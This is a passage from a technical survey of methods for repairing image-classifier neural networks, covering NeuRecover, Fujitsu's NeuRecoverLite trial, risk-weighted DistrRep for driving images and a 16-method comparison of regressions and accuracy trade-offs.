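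The independent comparison by You and colleagues included both NeuRecover and the later Arachne, and it gave no sign that NeuRecover causes fewer regressions. On handwritten digits, NeuRecover fixed about 10 of 105 errors and broke about 69 correct answers, while Arachne fixed about 13 and broke about 20. On CIFAR-10, NeuRecover fixed about 47 errors and broke about 68 correct answers, while Arachne fixed about 37 and broke about 37. On a set of faces, NeuRecover broke correct answers for 0.96% of all test images and Arachne for 0.17%. These figures are averages of three runs that varied a good deal, and they cover errors of every type, which is not the task NeuRecover suits best.

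NeuRecover was also slower, taking almost six and a half hours on CIFAR-10, while Arachne took 19 minutes. It was the only one of the 16 methods that needed earlier versions of the network. You and colleagues could not use it on their ImageNet network because they had downloaded it already trained, without its training history. It also failed on the version of CIFAR-10 with some colorless pictures, because the saved versions of the network differed too little to show which weights to change.

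### A trial on car images

The same requirement got in the way when Fujitsu tried the method on its own data. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, presented at SANER in 2023 and posted online in 2025, describes a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes, intended for security applications. Fujitsu had collected 10,186 images. Nobody had recorded the training history, so the team used a simplified method, NeuRecoverLite, which replaces lost and gained inputs with ordinary failures and successes:

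W_localized = (B_failed ∩ F_failed) \ (B_passed ∩ F_passed)

NeuRecoverLite also starts half the particles at the network's original weights, so the search begins with some candidates that break nothing. Arachne and NeuRecover draw all their starting values at random.

The team wanted to find out whether a repair could avoid regressions altogether, since many customers hold neural networks to the same standard as ordinary software. They tested for regressions at two levels. The first requires that the network's overall accuracy not fall, and the second that no image the network got right become wrong. The second requirement is much stricter, but the team applied it only to the group of images under repair, so a patch could break other images and still pass.

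The fitness function again added the share of failures fixed to α times the share of successes kept. It also included loss terms so that patches that fixed nothing could still receive different scores. As printed, these terms divide the loss after repair by the loss before it, which would reward patches for making the loss worse. According to the accompanying description, fitness rises as the loss falls, so the numerator and denominator are presumably swapped.

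An optional rule called "perfect intact" set a patch's fitness to zero if it broke even one of the positive inputs used in the search. Under this rule, a patch could not make up for a breakage with more fixes. The rule also gave the search less information, because a patch that broke one image scored the same as a patch that broke a hundred.

The team adjusted the settings by hand and tried 66 combinations, running each ten times. They carried out three experiments:

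- **Partly hidden cars.** The team found settings that kept overall accuracy from falling, but none that avoided breaking single inputs. They thought this target was harder because objects can hide a car in so many ways.
- **Cars seen from the front or back.** Here they avoided regressions at both levels, with a small gain in accuracy.
- **Front and back views after a change in the data.** The team made these views rare in training and common in the repair data, to imitate conditions that change after a system goes into use. With the zero-score rule switched on, they again avoided regressions at both levels, but the gain was smaller still.

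These are the best results from many attempts, and the team apparently picked them based on regressions on the test images. A company repairing a network for real use would have to choose the settings before seeing how they perform on new images, so it should expect somewhat worse results.

Raising α from 4 to 6 reduced both regressions and repairs. Unexpectedly, regressions increased when the team doubled the positive inputs from 500 to 1,000 in the second experiment. They attributed this to the fitness function, which uses proportions rather than counts, so each breakage lowers the score half as much when there are twice as many inputs. This division, which had made NeuRecover's search more stable, made this search more tolerant of individual breakages. The zero-score rule would avoid the problem because a single breakage reduces the score to zero whatever the sample size, but the team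 had switched it off in that experiment. In the third experiment, the team tried 16, 32, 53 and 76 weights, and 32 gave the fewest regressions.

When the team tried to rule out regressions on every individual training and test image, very few repairs remained, sometimes one and sometimes none. In some cases the search returned weights almost identical to the originals. The team concluded that preventing regressions on unseen images is inherently difficult. They still considered it useful to prevent regressions on known images, because a customer may at least want assurance that known problems have been solved.

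## DistrRep: repairing several errors according to their risk

A car that mistakes a pedestrian for something else may fail to brake, but mistaking a truck for a bus rarely changes how it drives. DistrRep therefore gives dangerous errors more weight when it scores patches, and it accepts extra harmless errors to get fewer dangerous ones.

### Which errors matter most

Tokui and colleagues discussed priorities of this kind at an informal workshop with practitioners from more than ten companies. The practitioners all agreed that repair should be able to target particular errors, but they had different targets in mind. These included the type of error the network makes most often and any error on an especially important label, such as mistaking a "stop" sign for something else. The practitioners also worried about errors that end in a dangerous answer, such as mistaking some other sign for "go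 ahead". Fixing the "stop" sign errors makes a network more likely to answer "stop", while fixing the "go ahead" errors makes it less likely to answer "go ahead".

For driving, a working group that included people from automotive companies drew up a prototype safety benchmark. According to NII, it sorts 12 misclassification types into three risk levels and combines them into a single score. A project poster by Ishikawa, Yoshioka and colleagues, *自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術*, shows how such an assessment works, with two sample rows. (Its risk levels go up to at least 5, so the numbering is presumably different.)

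| Error | Situation | Possible result | Risk level | Error rate | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian taken for motorcycle rider | Pedestrian in front of the car | Car hits the pedestrian without braking | 5 | 4% | Yes |
| Motorcycle rider taken for pedestrian | Another vehicle close behind | Car brakes needlessly and is hit from behind | 3 | 35% | No |

The two rows involve the same pair of labels, but the risk depends on which label is mistaken for the other. The less dangerous error is the unacceptable one here because it is almost nine times as frequent. A patch that made the network output "pedestrian" more often would improve the first row and worsen the second, much as Arachne's patch for cats worsened the results for dogs.

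### A patch for each error, then a merge

Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, in *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, presented DistrRep at ICST, a software testing conference, in April 2023. It needs a trained network, a set of labeled images for the repair and a risk-weighted score, which they call the repair evaluation metric. Ishikawa and Arcaini (2023), in *深層ニューラルネットワークに対する分散型修正技術 DistrRep*, describe the procedure:

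1. **Split the images.** DistrRep runs the network on the repair images and makes a separate group of negative inputs for each misclassification type in the score. It also keeps the positive inputs.
2. **Localize each error.** For each type, it looks for the few weights that seem most responsible.
3. **Search for each patch.** It searches for new values of those weights, which gives one specialized network per type. Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary single-error repair, of the kind Arachne does.
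4. **Merge the patches.** A further search combines the specialized networks into one, using the risk-weighted score to compare the combinations.

DistrRep splits up the errors because different errors may depend on different weights. A method that analyses all the failures together can miss a weight that matters a lot for one rare error. Arachne's poor results on random mixes of errors also suggest this.

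The merge is difficult when two patches would set the same weight to different values. In an invented example, a network mistakes 20 pedestrians for riders and 20 trains for buses. One weight, now at 0.4, affects both errors. The pedestrian patch would set it to 0.9 and the train patch to 0.1. Each pedestrian error adds 5 penalty points and each train error adds 1, so a lower total is better.

| Value of the weight | Pedestrian errors | Train errors | Cost at 5 to 1 | Cost at 1 to 1 |
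|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (train patch) | 28 | 6 | 146 | 34 |
| 0.4 (original) | 20 | 20 | 120 | 40 |
| 0.5 (halfway between the patches) | 16 | 22 | 102 | 38 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 27 | 72 | 36 |
| 0.9 (pedestrian patch) | 8 | 34 | 74 | 42 |

At 5 to 1, the best of these values is 0.7, which is in neither patch. It keeps almost all of the benefit for pedestrians and causes fewer train errors than the pedestrian patch would. But the network still makes more train errors than it did before the repair, even though the procedure began with a patch meant to fix them. If both errors counted equally, the train patch's value would be best. A real merge needs a search because it has to set many weights at once, and their effects interact.

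### Results on driving images

Li Calsi and colleagues tested DistrRep on three networks, using pictures of single objects cut out of a dataset of driving scenes. They report in their abstract that DistrRep was more effective than retraining and than repair methods that ignore risk. You and colleagues identify the dataset as BDD100K. Ishikawa and Arcaini give figures for only one of the three networks, EfficientNetB7, so their summary doesn't show whether this network is typical. The table shows average changes from the original network, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

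| Method | Change in risk-weighted score | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the repair images | +0.33 (−1.09 to +1.20) | +0.13 (−0.44 to +0.25) |
| The same, with training weighted by risk | +0.17 (−1.14 to +1.36) | −0.05 (−0.22 to +0.16) |
| Retraining on the repair images and the original data | +0.87 (+0.28 to +1.37) | +0.22 (+0.13 to +0.31) |
| The same, with training weighted by risk | −0.18 (−1.51 to +0.63) | −0.35 (−1.42 to −0.06) |
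| Arachne | −1.09 (−2.57 to +1.03) | −11.77 (−19.92 to −6.30) |
| Arachne aimed at the risk-weighted score | +1.44 (+0.38 to +2.94) | −18.30 (−20.38 to −15.24) |
| DistrRep | +7.57 (+6.79 to +8.42) | −5.80 (−7.82 to −4.18) |

The risk-weighted score in Ishikawa and Arcaini's table has no unit, so a gain of 7.57 does not mean 7.57% fewer dangerous errors. The gain can be compared with others in the same column, but not with the loss of accuracy. With that loss, DistrRep's network would make about 580 more errors than the original on 10,000 images.

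DistrRep's worst result on the score is more than twice the best result of any other method. Ishikawa and Arcaini write that only DistrRep improved the score, but their table shows small average gains for four of the six other methods. Retraining on all the data improved both the score and accuracy even in its worst result. Anyone who cannot accept a loss of accuracy would choose this method, but its gain in the score is about a ninth of DistrRep's.

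Putting risk into the objective was not enough by itself. Weighting the training by risk made both kinds of retraining slightly worse on average. When Arachne was aimed at the score, the score rose but accuracy fell sharply. This suggests that handling each error separately helps, but DistrRep may also benefit from changing more weights. It selects weights once for each error type, so it can probably change more in total than Arachne, and in the later RepTran experiments Arachne repaired far more when it could change more weights.

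Some of the lost accuracy may also come from errors that the score does not count. A classifier with ten labels can make 90 types of error, and the benchmark lists 12 of them. If the score leaves out the rest, a search can improve it by turning a listed error into an unlisted one, or through changes that make the network misclassify images it had classified correctly and that the score does not cover.

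### When the trade is worth making

A loss of nearly six points of accuracy is defensible if the new errors are mostly harmless. A single combined score cannot establish that, because a large improvement on pedestrians can hide a new problem with riders. The sample table on the poster is more useful for this decision because it lists a separate verdict for each type of error. An engineer could use the combined score to find a patch and then reject it if any single error rate had become unacceptable.

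Setting the weights also means judging how many accidents of one kind are as bad as one accident of another. In the invented example, 0.7 is the best of the five values as long as a pedestrian error is considered between about 1.1 and 7 times as bad as a train error. Above 7, the full pedestrian patch is best. So people don't have to agree on an exact ratio, but they need to check whether the ratios they would accept lead to the same patch.

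The project's automotive partners supplied the risk levels. They know how their cars respond to each error, and a misclassification is only dangerous if it changes what the car does. NII expected these levels to differ between companies and planned further trials based on each company's own policies and driving data. But pedestrians and the drivers behind also bear the risk, and a carmaker that gets complaints about needless braking has its own reasons for rating the risk of that error high or low. This seems a good argument for publishing the risk weights along with the results.

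Risk also depends on the situation. A pedestrian on the pavement and one in front of the car look much the same in a cropped picture, so a classifier given only the picture cannot treat them differently. The experiment measured how such pictures were labeled. Tests of the whole driving system would be needed to find out whether fewer dangerous labeling errors lead to fewer dangerous maneuvers.

There is a cheaper way to take risk into account, which leaves the network alone. Instead of choosing the most probable label, the system can choose the answer a with the lowest expected harm:

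expected harm of a = Σ_c p(c) × (harm of taking c for a)

Here p(c) is the probability that the network gives to label c. Suppose it gives 0.3 to "pedestrian" and 0.7 to "rider", and that mistaking a pedestrian for a rider is five times as harmful as the reverse. The expected harm is then 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for answering "rider" and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for answering "pedestrian", so the system answers "pedestrian". This method works only if the probabilities are fairly reliable, and it will not correct a network that is confidently wrong. It is still the obvious thing to try first, but Ishikawa and Arcaini's table does not include it, so it is hard to say how much of DistrRep's gain required changing the weights.

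### Later work by the same researchers

DistrRep chooses the suspect weights for each error once, before changing them. But the gradient and forward impact of a weight depend on the values of other weights, so a partly finished repair can make the original choice outdated. *Adaptive Search-based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, GECCO, July 2023) presents a method that repeats fault localization during the repair and moves the search to the new suspect weights.

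Ishikawa and colleagues report on their poster that this adaptive repair outperformed ordinary repair. They also report that it went through several intermediate searches, which they take as a sign that the faults "shift" as the network changes. That may read too much into the searches, because rankings based on gradients will change after almost any change to the weights, whether or not the cause of the error has moved. The better results are a stronger reason to repeat the localization.

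In machine learning, "federated" usually describes methods that let several organizations improve a shared model without pooling their data. *Federated Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2024 workshop paper by Li Calsi, Laurent and colleagues, applies the term to repair. The idea has a clear appeal for carmakers, who may be unwilling to give competitors their pictures of failures.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, presented at the same workshop, Mancu, Laurent and colleagues (2024) questioned the habit of repairing a network only after training has finished. They tried different combinations of training time and repair on two real-world datasets and found that repairing earlier can help.

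The group has since moved beyond classifiers of single objects. Paolo Arcaini's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2024 paper on repairing neural networks that control physical systems, guided by requirements for the whole system. Meeting such requirements is closer to what matters in a car than labelling a cropped picture correctly. A 2025 paper deals with semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. Arcaini also helped develop RepTran in 2026.

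### DistrRep among 16 methods

The comparison that You and colleagues posted in December 2025 also covers DistrRep. They did it partly because an earlier interview study had found that companies were not using repair methods. Practitioners did not trust results from incompatible experiments, and they feared that repairs would damage properties the experiments had not measured. You and colleagues found 36 methods in the literature, could replicate or adapt only some of them, and tested 16 on five image datasets.

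Besides accuracy and repair rate, they measured how often the repair made correct answers wrong, how long it took, and how easily tiny deliberate changes to an image could fool the repaired network (adversarial robustness). On two datasets they also measured fairness, meaning how differently the network treated groups of images, such as faces of people of different races.

DistrRep needs a ranking of errors by importance, so You and colleagues gave priority to vehicles on CIFAR-10 and set similar priorities on two other datasets. They left out handwritten digits and faces, which have no natural ranking of this kind. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

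| Dataset | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 10 of 690 | about 37 | −0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 with some colorless pictures | about 155 of 3,450 | about 300 | −1.4 |
| ImageNet | about 14 of 7,100 | about 330 | −1.3 |

These results show DistrRep's drawbacks but not its benefits. You and colleagues did not report a risk-weighted score, so it is unclear whether the 330 broken ImageNet answers were a reasonable trade-off. They recommend DistrRep for tasks with definite priorities and risk levels, and advise against it where fairness matters. They give the face dataset as an example of the latter, which is odd because they never ran DistrRep on faces. On the one dataset where they measured its effect on fairness, fairness improved slightly.

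The main finding was that no method repaired errors best while also improving accuracy and preserving all the other properties. HUDD, which retrains a network on images similar to its typical failures, came close on the version of CIFAR-10 with colorless pictures, where it fixed 29% of the errors and raised accuracy by 3.3 points. But it also broke correct answers on 6.6% of the test images, and it made the network easier to fool on all five datasets. Another method, GenMuNN, broke almost nothing, but it fixed no errors on four of the five datasets.

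Of the 63 usable combinations of method and dataset, only 11 repaired more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy. Ten of those came from methods that work on the whole network, mostly by retraining it. You and colleagues put the average repair rate at 14.8% for these methods (the individual results in their table average closer to 20%) and at 7.3% for methods that change selected weights. The first group broke correct answers on 1.9% of all test images and the second on 1.7%. This weakens the case that changing fewer weights does less harm, although the averages leave out five cases in which methods of the first group lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10%. The second group also mixes cautious searches such as Arachne with methods that train the selected weights aggressively.

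You and your colleagues also tried keeping the original network and combining its answers with those of the repaired one, for example by averaging their confidence in each label. In the case you describe in detail, a face classifier repaired with Apricot, this reduced both the damage to fairness and robustness and the number of broken answers, while accuracy stayed fairly high. But the system must then run two networks for every image, which may be too slow or expensive in a car.
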